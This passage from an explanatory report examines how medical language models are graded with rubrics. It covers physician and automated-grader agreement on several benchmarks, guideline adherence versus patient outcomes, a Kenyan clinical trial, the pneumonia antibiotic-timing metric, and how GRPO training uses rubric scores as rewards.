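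The 81.8% overstates disagreement between physicians, because it also includes variation that arises when some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise in physicians' judgement, which therefore seems too strong. The kappa above allows a rough correction. Two physicians grading the same case share about 36% of the variance in their verdicts. The criterion explains about 16 points of that, so about 20 points reflect features of the particular conversation and answer that both physicians recognised. Removing those 20 points from the 81.8% leaves roughly 61% for differences between physicians on individual cases.

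Some of those differences presumably reflect real disagreement, and others are due to chance, such as a lapse of attention. The data don't show which are which, because no physician graded the same case twice. Chance may matter a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) and gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

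Borgohain and Mariathas contrast their intraclass correlation of 2.4% with one of 0.43 for clinicians in the medical evaluation MedHELM, and suggest that HealthBench's yes/no format may explain the difference. But the 2.4% is the share of variance that comes from the raters, so a low value is good, whereas agreement between clinicians is normally expressed as the share that comes from what they rate. The closer HealthBench equivalent is the 0.36.

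### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to explain why physicians disagreed. The criterion being graded accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for the theme of responding under uncertainty to 30.0% for seeking context, and no two medical specialties differed reliably. A model using simple features such as the length of the answer could barely predict which cases physicians would disagree on, and a model using the full text did no better than chance. Developers therefore can't easily identify contested cases in advance and send only those to a panel.

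Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

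Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. In a second set of labels, disagreement was 35.3% when the conversation lacked enough context and 25.8% when it had enough. Physicians apparently find it easier to agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled than to agree on how it should handle missing information, such as the kidney result in the urinary example.

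These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They may also exaggerate the effect of missing information, because conversations that lack context may be graded on different criteria. For example, graders may find "asks for the relevant details" harder to judge than "recommends emergency care", whatever the conversation.

Disagreement among physicians also limits how often an automated grader can match them. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one and contradicts the other, so even an ideal grader could match only about 89% of physicians' verdicts. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians. Physicians compared with one another score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one physician on these criteria, though a single physician is not a very reliable grader.

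### Automated graders on guideline-based benchmarks

Developers of benchmarks built from guidelines report much higher agreement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes the most careful validation, that of Med Evidence Bench. Its developers randomly sampled three laboratory cases for each of 53 diseases or conditions and collected one model's answers to these 159 cases. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria each gave 1,296 verdicts, without seeing the verdicts of the other physicians or the grader. The grader, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.86 against the physicians' majority vote.

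The developers also compared each physician with the other two, with a fourth physician settling any disagreement. Macro-F1 averaged 0.904 and kappa averaged 0.81. These averages provide a proper baseline for the grader's result, which most validations lack. Agreement varies considerably with what the graders had to judge.

| What the criterion concerns | Kappa, grader with majority | Kappa, average physician with the others |
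|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Critical errors | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Stating the right evidence | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Graders agree almost perfectly on whether an answer calculated an index correctly. They agree least on whether it applied the evidence correctly to the patient, where one physician's kappa was only 0.48. The automated grader had higher values on such criteria, which its developers attribute partly to ambiguity in the reference verdicts. The higher values therefore don't show that it judges better than doctors.

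Critical errors were the only category in which the grader did worse than the average physician. The sample contains only 17 such errors, too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference. But a single critical error reduces the score for the whole item to zero, so the three missed errors would have left unsafe answers with whatever points they had otherwise earned.

The validation sample also excluded the 852 short scenarios, which make up more than half of the benchmark's items. All the answers in the sample came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and another model's answers might be easier or harder to grade.

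In the lung cancer benchmark described in *GAPS*, three language models from different developers vote on each criterion. Across all 92 questions, their verdicts matched the consensus of five senior clinical experts 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. *GAPS* concludes that the grader is as reliable as an expert, but it doesn't report how often the five experts agreed before reaching a consensus. A typical expert's agreement with the consensus could therefore be higher or lower than 90%.

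A 10% disagreement rate can also affect a score more than one might expect. Each question has about 18 criteria, so if the errors were spread evenly, the grader would differ from the experts on nearly two per answer. Some of these errors would cancel out over many questions, but they could easily change the score for one. A wrong verdict on a criterion for dangerous advice would have an especially large effect, since that criterion can set the score to zero.

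### Half-right answers in CPGBench

Tan and colleagues checked CPGBench in two ways. They recruited 56 clinicians to rate the quality of its artificial conversations. To check the automated grader, GPT-4o, they had clinicians and postgraduate-level medical students mark 600 answers for each task (eight models' responses to 75 conversations). Kappa between these human markers and GPT-4o was 0.84 for whether a model had recognised the recommendation in a conversation, 0.62 for whether it had named the right guideline, and 0.70 for whether its reply adhered to the recommendation.

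Human graders could give 0, 0.5 or 1, while GPT-4o could give only 0 or 1. Tan and colleagues calculated these kappas after leaving out every answer that a person had marked 0.5, which removed about 41% of the answers for recognition and 44% for adherence. The kappas therefore describe agreement only on the clear cases, which are the easiest to grade.

GPT-4o still had to grade the half-right answers, and it scored 43% of them as adherent and 57% as not adherent. A stricter or more lenient grader could change a model's adherence rate considerably while still agreeing with people on every clear case. In one example of generous grading, the recommendation was to use tebentafusp, an immunotherapy drug, for a cancer of the eye. The answer mentioned only that newer therapies "like immunotherapy or targeted treatments" might be options, and GPT-4o counted it as adherent.

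Tan and colleagues also had a second group of people mark 150 of the answers. Kappa between the two groups was 0.81 for adherence, 0.73 for naming the guideline and 0.53 for recognition. The recognition figure can't be fairly compared with the kappa of 0.84 between the grader and people, because only the 0.53 includes answers marked 0.5.

### Google's four-point grader

Bergamaschi and colleagues use a four-point scale, so their grader must judge how serious a fault is as well as whether it exists. They compared grades from Gemini 3.8 Flash, their grader, with physicians' ratings of 200 AI-written plans. The grader gave the same grade as the physician for 178 plans (89%) and came within one grade for 192. When they repeated the grading, 98.5% of the grades stayed the same. At least 95.5% of the grades stayed the same when they reordered the grader's instructions or changed the length of the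 answers without changing the clinical actions.

The repeatability is reassuring, but the 89% figure probably overstates how well the grader would match new ratings, because Bergamaschi and colleagues adjusted its instructions using the same 200 plans. The figure may also be high partly because the top grade was common. On the main benchmark, unaided models earned it for about 72% to 83% of their answers. If the calibration plans were similar, a grader that gave every plan the top grade would have matched most of the ratings.

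Physicians rated only one of the 200 plans a major deviation, the grade for contraindicated treatments, unsafe doses and missed emergencies, so the calibration provides almost no evidence on whether the grader can recognise a dangerous plan. On the main benchmark, the grader found major deviations in fewer than 1% of answers. The answers may be that safe, or the grader may have missed major deviations. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an independent test that includes more severe errors and plans written by physicians. They had already used the grader to score plans from nine primary care doctors.

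### Whether two experts would write the same rubric

All the validations so far take the criteria as given. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether experts agree on what to reward. They studied Hyperscribe, software that turns recordings of consultations into notes for a patient's record. For each of 823 consultation segments, two of 20 clinicians each independently wrote a weighted rubric for a good note, producing 1,646 rubrics in total.

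Shah and colleagues checked each rubric against the judgement of the clinician who wrote it. The clinician chose the best and worst of several notes, and a language model then used the rubric to score both notes three times. They accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. The median difference in score between repeated runs was zero.

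Shah and colleagues then used both clinicians' rubrics to rank the same ten notes for each case. They measured the similarity of the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of notes that both rubrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of the software and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rubrics put 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

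A rubric can faithfully represent one clinician's opinion, and a model can apply it consistently, but a different note would often score higher on another clinician's rubric. Some of the later fall in tau is probably due to better software. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and notes are hard to rank when all of them are nearly perfect. But the rankings differed substantially even before that improvement.

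Clinicians could start from a ready-made draft, and every rubric had to include a criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the existing record. These shared elements may have made the rubrics more alike. But the study graded the fidelity of clinical notes, not medical advice, and opinions may differ more about what makes a good note than about treatment. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the study and employed or contracted several of its authors.

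Rubrics written by a language model produced rankings of the notes that matched those from a clinician's rubric about as closely as another clinician's did, at least for the last three versions. Each model-written rubric cost about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Shah and colleagues warn against treating this as clinical equivalence, because two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. Similar rankings are therefore weak evidence that experts would accept the model's criteria.

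Tan and colleagues asked clinicians whether it was reasonable to expect the doctor's next reply to include the target recommendation, which was taken from a guideline. Different clinicians repeated the task for 300 conversations. The two sets of marks were identical for 86.6% of these conversations, with a kappa of 0.29, which is low partly because most conversations got the top mark. CPGBench fails any reply that omits the recommendation, even in the conversations where the clinicians' marks differed.

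### Whether guidelines raise agreement

Several researchers argue that criteria should come from guidelines because this would make grading more consistent. *GAPS* argues that when people write and weight criteria by hand, their subjective standards can vary from question to question, and that criteria derived from evidence are more uniform. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary, Mutisya and colleagues suggest that relying on expert opinion instead of version-controlled guidelines may amplify disagreement. This is plausible because an exact limit taken from a guideline gives graders less room to disagree.

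The published figures seem to support it.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Experts with experts | Grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | General criteria agreed by physicians | Kappa about 0.36 | Macro-F1 0.709 |
| Med Evidence Bench | Case-specific, linked to guidelines and similar sources | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.86, macro-F1 0.930 |
| *GAPS* | Question-specific, derived from a guideline and the studies it cites | Not reported | Kappa 0.77 |
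| CPGBench (adherence) | One guideline recommendation | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.70, without half-right answers |

Physicians also agree much more on Med Evidence Bench than on HealthBench, so a better automated grader can't explain the gap between the two. But the benchmarks differ in many ways besides the origin of their criteria. HealthBench's physicians judged answers against broad criteria meant to fit many conversations, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that most of these criteria involve value judgements. Each criterion in Med Evidence Bench describes one specific behaviour in one case. A physician could write equally specific criteria from experience, and criteria drawn from a guideline could still be vague if written carelessly.

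The benchmarks also differ in the information they provide. Med Evidence Bench's validation cases contain full laboratory reports, while many HealthBench conversations omit important facts. This could account for much of the gap in agreement. In HealthBench conversations without uncertainty, physicians disagreed in only 13.2% of cases. If the pass rate there was also 77%, kappa would be about 0.63, much closer to the values for the guideline-based benchmarks. HealthBench's criteria were no more closely tied to guidelines in those conversations than in the others.

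The studies also measure agreement against different standards. HealthBench mostly compares individual physicians with each other. GAPS uses a consensus of five experts and Med Evidence Bench uses a majority of three, so one expert's unusual opinion has less effect. CPGBench leaves out the hardest answers when it measures its grader. Combining expert opinions and leaving out hard answers both tend to raise measured agreement, whatever the source of the criteria.

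Med Evidence Bench allows a better test of whether linking medical claims to evidence is enough to make graders agree, because its rules for doing so apply throughout. Physicians' average kappa ranged from 0.92 for calculations to 0.62 for applying evidence to the patient and for recommending next steps. Agreement therefore depended heavily on what graders had to judge, even when the criteria came from the same controlled set of sources.

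The HealthBench analysis suggests that changing the criteria might not reduce disagreement much, since the choice of criterion explained little of it. However, the analysis compares 34 criteria of broadly the same style, so it can't show what would happen with criteria that state exact doses and thresholds. Criteria with more evaluative wording produced somewhat more disagreement, but the wording and length of criteria and answers together explained only about 1% of the variation between cases.

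A proper experiment would have the same physicians grade the same answers with two equally specific rubrics, one derived from a guideline and one written from experience. None of these studies does this. Another useful study would have several people independently convert the same guideline into a rubric, then compare the results. Those rubrics might be more similar than the ones in Shah and colleagues, because the writers would start from the same recommendations. The writers could still disagree about which recommendations to include, how much each should count, and whether "consider an antibiotic" should become a requirement.

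Until someone runs such an experiment, the better-supported advice is to make criteria specific and give graders the facts they need. A guideline can supply only part of this. Knowing NICE's limit of 45, for example, doesn't help a grader decide whether "assuming her kidneys are fine" counts as checking kidney function. The rubric writer can settle that without further evidence from the guideline by changing the criterion to "asks for the eGFR or uses the value given".

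## Guideline adherence and sound advice

Graders can agree that an answer follows a guideline even when the advice is wrong for the patient. Good advice requires recalling the recommendation, applying it to the patient described, and recognizing when something about the patient makes a different course better. The patient's recovery depends on many factors besides the answer.

The urinary infection example shows how these steps differ. A model that can state NICE's eGFR limit for nitrofurantoin can recall the recommendation. If it uses that limit to choose trimethoprim for the woman with an eGFR of 38, it has applied the recommendation, so its answer adheres to the guideline. If she also takes methotrexate, which is dangerous with trimethoprim, the same answer is unsound. Whether she recovers would not show whether the advice was good, because some bladder infections clear up without antibiotics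 and others are resistant to a correctly chosen one.

### A patient who doesn't fit the guideline

Kaul and Khurshid's example of a prescribing cascade comes from a published case report about an 87-year-old woman. She has an irregular heart rhythm and heart failure, is unsteady on her feet and often misses her medicines. Her ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, has fallen below 40%. One of her drugs, diltiazem, has made her feet swell. She takes furosemide for the swelling and another drug for her low potassium, which the furosemide has worsened.

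OpenEvidence's answer raised the dose of furosemide, added two drugs, and suggested considering a third. Her physician replaced diltiazem with losartan, reduced the furosemide, and switched her metoprolol to a once-daily form. The physician's plan successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. But standard treatment for a reduced ejection fraction combines four classes of drug. OpenEvidence's plan covers all four and the physician's covers only two, so a rubric with one criterion per class would rank OpenEvidence's plan higher.

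The conflict between guidelines and good care in this case is less clear than it first appears. Heart failure guidelines advise against diltiazem when the ejection fraction is low. When Kaul and Khurshid gave ChatGPT for Clinicians the same question, it recommended stopping or tapering the drug, although it also missed the cascade. Following the guidance completely would therefore have removed the cause of the swelling. The physician departed from the guideline mainly by not adding more drugs for a woman who already struggled to take the ones she had. That seems sensible, but one good result can't show that she would have done worse on all four drug classes.

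A patient's preferences and local conditions can also justify departing from a guideline. Someone who has had a serious fall may refuse a blood thinner that the guideline recommends, and a drug that requires regular blood tests is poor advice where there is no laboratory. A rubric writer can allow for this by giving credit either for recommending the drug or for withholding it for a reason supported by the case. But the writer then needs to know which reasons are good, and a guideline for a single disease often doesn't list them.

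### How well models follow guidelines

Tan and colleagues used CPGBench to test eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. In the recognition task, a model read the whole conversation, including the doctor's use of the recommendation, and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. In the adherence task, the model had to write the doctor's next reply.

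| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

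Recognition did not predict adherence well. The small Llama model recognised recommendations as often as GPT-5 but followed them about a third as often, while Baichuan-M2 came last for recognition and third for adherence. Tan and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge of guidelines is much better than their application of them. The comparison probably exaggerates this gap, because a model can find the recommendation in the recognition task by reading the conversation carefully, while a sensible reply can still fail the adherence task.

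Med Evidence Bench, published in November 2026, tested ten newer systems and found an even larger difference. According to *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, every system scored at least 0.975 (311 of 319 correct) on the multiple-choice questions about guidelines. Scores fell to 0.292–0.658 on the short scenarios and 0.182–0.447 on the real laboratory reports.

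Switching from multiple-choice to open questions caused some of this drop, and the benchmark's developers acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to difficulty alone. Their breakdown of the laboratory cases is more useful because it shows where the systems lost points.

| Step | Mean score of the ten systems | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant findings | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
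| Calculations | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Stating the right evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |
| Avoiding the listed critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 |

Every system did better at applying evidence than at stating it. The criteria for stating evidence require the answer to give the rule and name a source, but a system can apply a rule without mentioning either. Many doctors would lose those points too. The low scores for next steps are more worrying, because the patient or doctor would act on them. A good total doesn't guarantee useful advice, since Baichuan-M4 had the second-highest total on the laboratory cases but the lowest score for recommendations.

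The Gemini models in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study look much better. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave adherent answers in 83.1% of cases without help and in 96.2% when its prompt included the exact section of the article behind each case. The second condition is close to a reading test, because the reference plan came from the same section. The percentages also can't be compared with Med Evidence Bench's scores, which add up points for each step and source instead of grading the plan as a whole.

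Finding the right guidance was harder than following it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five articles by title, it picked the right one in 97.3% of treatment cases, where the disease was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of diagnosis cases, where the symptoms could fit many diseases. The laboratory reports in Med Evidence Bench pose a similar problem because the questions don't indicate which guideline applies.

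### Physicians with AI help

Bergamaschi and colleagues also asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 invented cases, one physician per case. The physicians could consult ordinary reference works but not AI. Immediately after submitting a plan, they read a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise their plan. The table shows the share of plans that received the top grade.

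| Type of case | Cases | Physician alone | After reading the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The grade improved in 51 cases and fell in six. The physicians mostly added tests, possible diagnoses, treatments and referrals they had left out. But they also added an inappropriate test or treatment in eight cases and dropped a required test in seven. One physician rejected the AI's advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, without waiting for a second test to confirm the diagnosis.

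The rise is large, but it's unclear how much of it came from the AI. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, and doctors might have improved some plans just by reviewing them again. The grader had also not been tested on plans written by physicians. The 50.5% isn't a fair measure of how well these doctors practise, because more than half the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine.

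Higher adherence may also partly reflect longer plans. In a real clinic, doctors spread tests over several visits and leave out those unlikely to help, whereas a model can list every test without consequence. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their grading penalizes omissions more heavily than extra tests and referrals. They cite one study in which language models recommended more expensive care than the treating doctors did, and another in which doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than an AI's. Some of the additions in the Google study would probably have helped patients, but the study can't show which ones.

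### The case for grading against outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI neglects what happens to real patients after treatment. They start from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that medicine exists to improve these outcomes and that success at an earlier step doesn't guarantee it. For example, randomised trials showed that screening for breast, prostate and lung cancer was less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Similarly, software that helps a doctor find more polyps during a colonoscopy may mostly find ones that would never have caused harm.

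They then argue that language models don't learn about treatment the way doctors do. A doctor in training sees patients improve or get worse after treatment. Of the medical models Kaul and Khurshid surveyed, only a few small ones had trained on treatments paired with outcomes, and those were built from sequences of events in health records rather than from language. Their argument holds for the raw data, but it understates what the larger models can learn from text, because those models train on published trials that report outcomes.

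The next premise is that the texts and opinions used in place of outcomes are unreliable sources of correct answers. Kaul and Khurshid describe a young woman whose repeated attacks of pancreatitis stopped after her doctors gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They wrote a multiple-choice question about her and gave Gemini the drug's official label, as the developers of one benchmark had done to check their answers. Gemini confirmed "ineffective" as correct. With the case report attached, it chose "effective, with low certainty". The label didn't mention her condition, and Gemini had treated that omission as evidence that the drug wouldn't work. A grader could make the same mistake with a guideline that doesn't mention a treatment.

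Following a guideline may help a doctor defend a malpractice claim, but departing from one isn't in itself malpractice. An answer based on guidelines may therefore be "merely defensible rather than accurate", as Kaul and Khurshid put it.

A grader that often agrees with physicians may still make many factual mistakes. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors in 5,105 cases, and all three agreed in 66.2% of them. Even if every unanimous verdict was right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, because the data don't show who was right in the other cases.

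Kaul and Khurshid traced the criteria of HealthBench Professional and found that physicians' rubrics also rest largely on guidelines. They set aside 150 of the 1,135 criteria because these didn't concern clinical facts or decisions. Guidelines or similar documents supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. They lower this figure to 86% to allow for sorting errors. The documents contradicted 28 criteria, didn't address 67, and stated that evidence or consensus was lacking for 9. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that physicians faced with an abstract grading task may defer to documents instead of drawing on their full experience.

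That comparison is weaker than it looks because the percentages measure different things. The 86% is the share of physicians' criteria that a guideline supports, while the studies of practice mostly measure the share of recommended care that patients receive. A doctor who did half of what a guideline recommended and nothing else would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. The gap therefore doesn't show that physicians apply a different standard when writing rubrics than when treating patients.

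The 28 contradictions may be more useful than the 881 matches. Each could be a physician's mistake, an outdated guideline or a justified departure, and the counts don't show which. Specialists could review all 28 to estimate how often following the guideline conflicts with giving sound advice in this benchmark. They would also need to check some of the matches, because a criterion can repeat a guideline's words and still be wrong for the patient in the question.

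Few existing tests avoid these problems. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 published language-model evaluations that nominally involved treatment, and 702 took guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used real outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid recommend training models on patients' records over time and testing whether they can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They would keep human judges for qualities such as empathy, and they call for a gradual shift.

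### What guidelines have in their favour

The obvious reply is that good guidelines already rest on outcomes because, as Tan and colleagues point out, panels draw on the available studies. A grader couldn't use one patient's outcome instead, because nobody knows what would have happened to that patient under different advice. Finding out whether a treatment works requires comparing many patients, and a guideline summarises such comparisons in a form that a grader can apply to a single answer.

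A guideline is also a shared standard that outsiders can check. Someone who disputes a criterion in Med Evidence Bench can look up the linked passage and argue over whether it supports the criterion. Nobody can do that with a physician's unwritten judgement, and it would be hard to do with a prediction from a model trained on private health records.

Trials also have limits, some of which Kaul and Khurshid concede. A trial usually reports an average effect, and strict entry rules may exclude patients like the 87-year-old woman. Kaul and Khurshid respond that researchers can allow for known biases in a trial's design and use data on individual participants to estimate effects in smaller groups. But a model that predicted trial results perfectly might still fail to ask whether a woman with a urinary infection was pregnant.

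The claim that guidelines rest on outcomes is weaker for some recommendations, because panels also make recommendations where the evidence is thin. The benchmarks described earlier score these the same way as well-supported ones, so the claim is strongest for a score limited to recommendations with good evidence. Outcome data seem most useful for checking and correcting the criteria, while guidelines remain the more practical standard for grading individual answers.

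### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured both the quality of treatment plans and what happened to patients in a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide most of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI assistant and 51 to work without it. The assistant, based on GPT-4o and instructed to follow Kenyan national guidelines, read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

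An expert panel of six family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the assistant as without it (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Diagnoses and clinical notes improved by similar amounts.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or coming to harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, a range that includes no difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly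 across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

The trial therefore doesn't rule out that better plans help patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible, and two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear.

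The results also suggest that better plans might change outcomes so little because officers often didn't turn good advice into treatment. In 1,000 consultations with a red alert, the panel rated about 92% of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought their decision to follow or ignore it was unjustified in 716. The trial also found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly.

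Some of the improvement may also have been in what officers wrote rather than in how they treated patients. The panel judged plans from the medical record, and officers could copy parts of the AI's advice into it. Graders applying a rubric to the same records would have the same difficulty telling a better plan from better treatment.

This single trial tested a model from 2024 in a private network that already audited its care, so it doesn't settle whether newer assistants improve health. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) also describes the effects of such systems on patient outcomes as uncertain. That systematic review searched publications from 2011 through 2025.

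### Checklists in clinical exams

Medical schools have debated the value of checklists since long before language models existed. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, students move between short tasks, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner either ticks off actions on a checklist or gives a global rating, an overall judgement of the student's performance.

In 1998, Regehr and colleagues compared checklist scores with experts' global ratings in an exam for 53 surgical trainees. The global ratings were more consistent from one task to another and better reflected the trainees' level of training. Having the examiners fill in a checklist as well didn't improve the global ratings. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) studied psychiatric skills and concluded, in the words of their title, that *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*.

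One likely explanation is that experienced doctors take shortcuts. They may recognise a pattern early and skip questions that a student would ask, and each skipped question counts as an omission on a checklist. This could also have lowered the physicians' scores in the Google study. But checklists did better in later exams for internal medicine trainees. Checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with training on 13 of 27 tasks, and the ratings rose without the checklist scores on only one task. The problem therefore probably depends on what the checklist contains and which skill the task tests.

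Basing the checklist on evidence could make it less arbitrary. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, particularly for physical examinations, where tradition and place of training influence opinion. Evidence can show that a physical sign is useless and should come off the list, but not whether a doctor who skipped a useful item had good reason to.

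For medical AI, global ratings would be a useful check on rubrics. If experts consistently preferred answers with lower rubric scores, developers would know that something was wrong with the criteria. But global ratings couldn't replace rubrics, because they require an expert to rate every answer and don't show what the expert rewarded.

### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

American hospitals' experience with pneumonia is a warning about turning a sensible recommendation into a score. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* describes a study of nearly 14,000 older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme. Among those who had not taken antibiotics before reaching hospital, 11.6% of the patients treated within four hours died within 30 days, compared with 12.7% of those treated later. The study was observational, so the delay may not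 have caused the extra deaths. A 2003 guideline recommended the four-hour limit, and hospitals soon had to report how often they met it. Some insurers linked payments to the result.

*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in the first half of 2003 with those admitted in the first half of 2005.

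| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Pneumonia confirmed as the final diagnosis | 75.9% | 58.9% |

The hospital's score improved while its diagnoses became less accurate. Calculating from the percentages, doctors later ruled out pneumonia in about 131 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia, up from about 48. Antibiotic use per patient also increased, and mortality didn't change significantly.

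*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) found a similar problem when the target for giving antibiotics fell from eight hours to four. The odds that a patient admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis met the standard criteria for the disease fell by 39%. The average wait for antibiotics was already under four hours and hardly changed, going from 167 minutes to 158.

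National data didn't show the same harm. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting began and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterwards. Hospitals with higher scores mostly had shorter waiting times for all patients, which is a real improvement. But the study couldn't check whether the diagnoses were correct or identify which hospitals had money at stake. The harm may have been limited to certain hospitals, and the before-and-after comparisons can't prove that the rule caused it.

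The measure's administrators still extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The infectious disease society that made the original recommendation dropped the time limit and advised only that patients receive their first dose in the emergency department.

The recommendation was reasonable for people who had pneumonia, but the score left out everyone who didn't. A benchmark has the same problem if every case comes from a recommendation that applies to the patient, as in CPGBench. A model that recommended antibiotics to everyone with a cough could do well on a set of pneumonia cases. To expose this fault, developers would have to include patients who have a cough but no pneumonia, and give credit for withholding antibiotics.

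## Rubric scores as training rewards

When developers train a language model on rubric scores, an algorithm changes the model so that it produces more of whatever scores well. By contrast, doctors in a hospital that reports its antibiotic timing can still ignore the target when it doesn't suit a patient.

### One round of training

The five rubric-trained systems described below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for training models on mathematics. With a rubric, one round works as follows:

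1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually between 4 and 16. It chooses words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A grader, almost always another language model, gives a verdict on each criterion for each answer.
3. A program combines the verdicts into a score for each answer, typically with some version of the standard formula.
4. The program compares each score with the rest of the group. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above average.
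5. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one round can move the model.

If *s*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *s̄* the group's mean score and *σ* its standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4, so they differ from it by −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The standard deviation is √((0.04 + 0 + 0 + 0.04)/4), or about 0.141. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, while the two middle answers have no effect.

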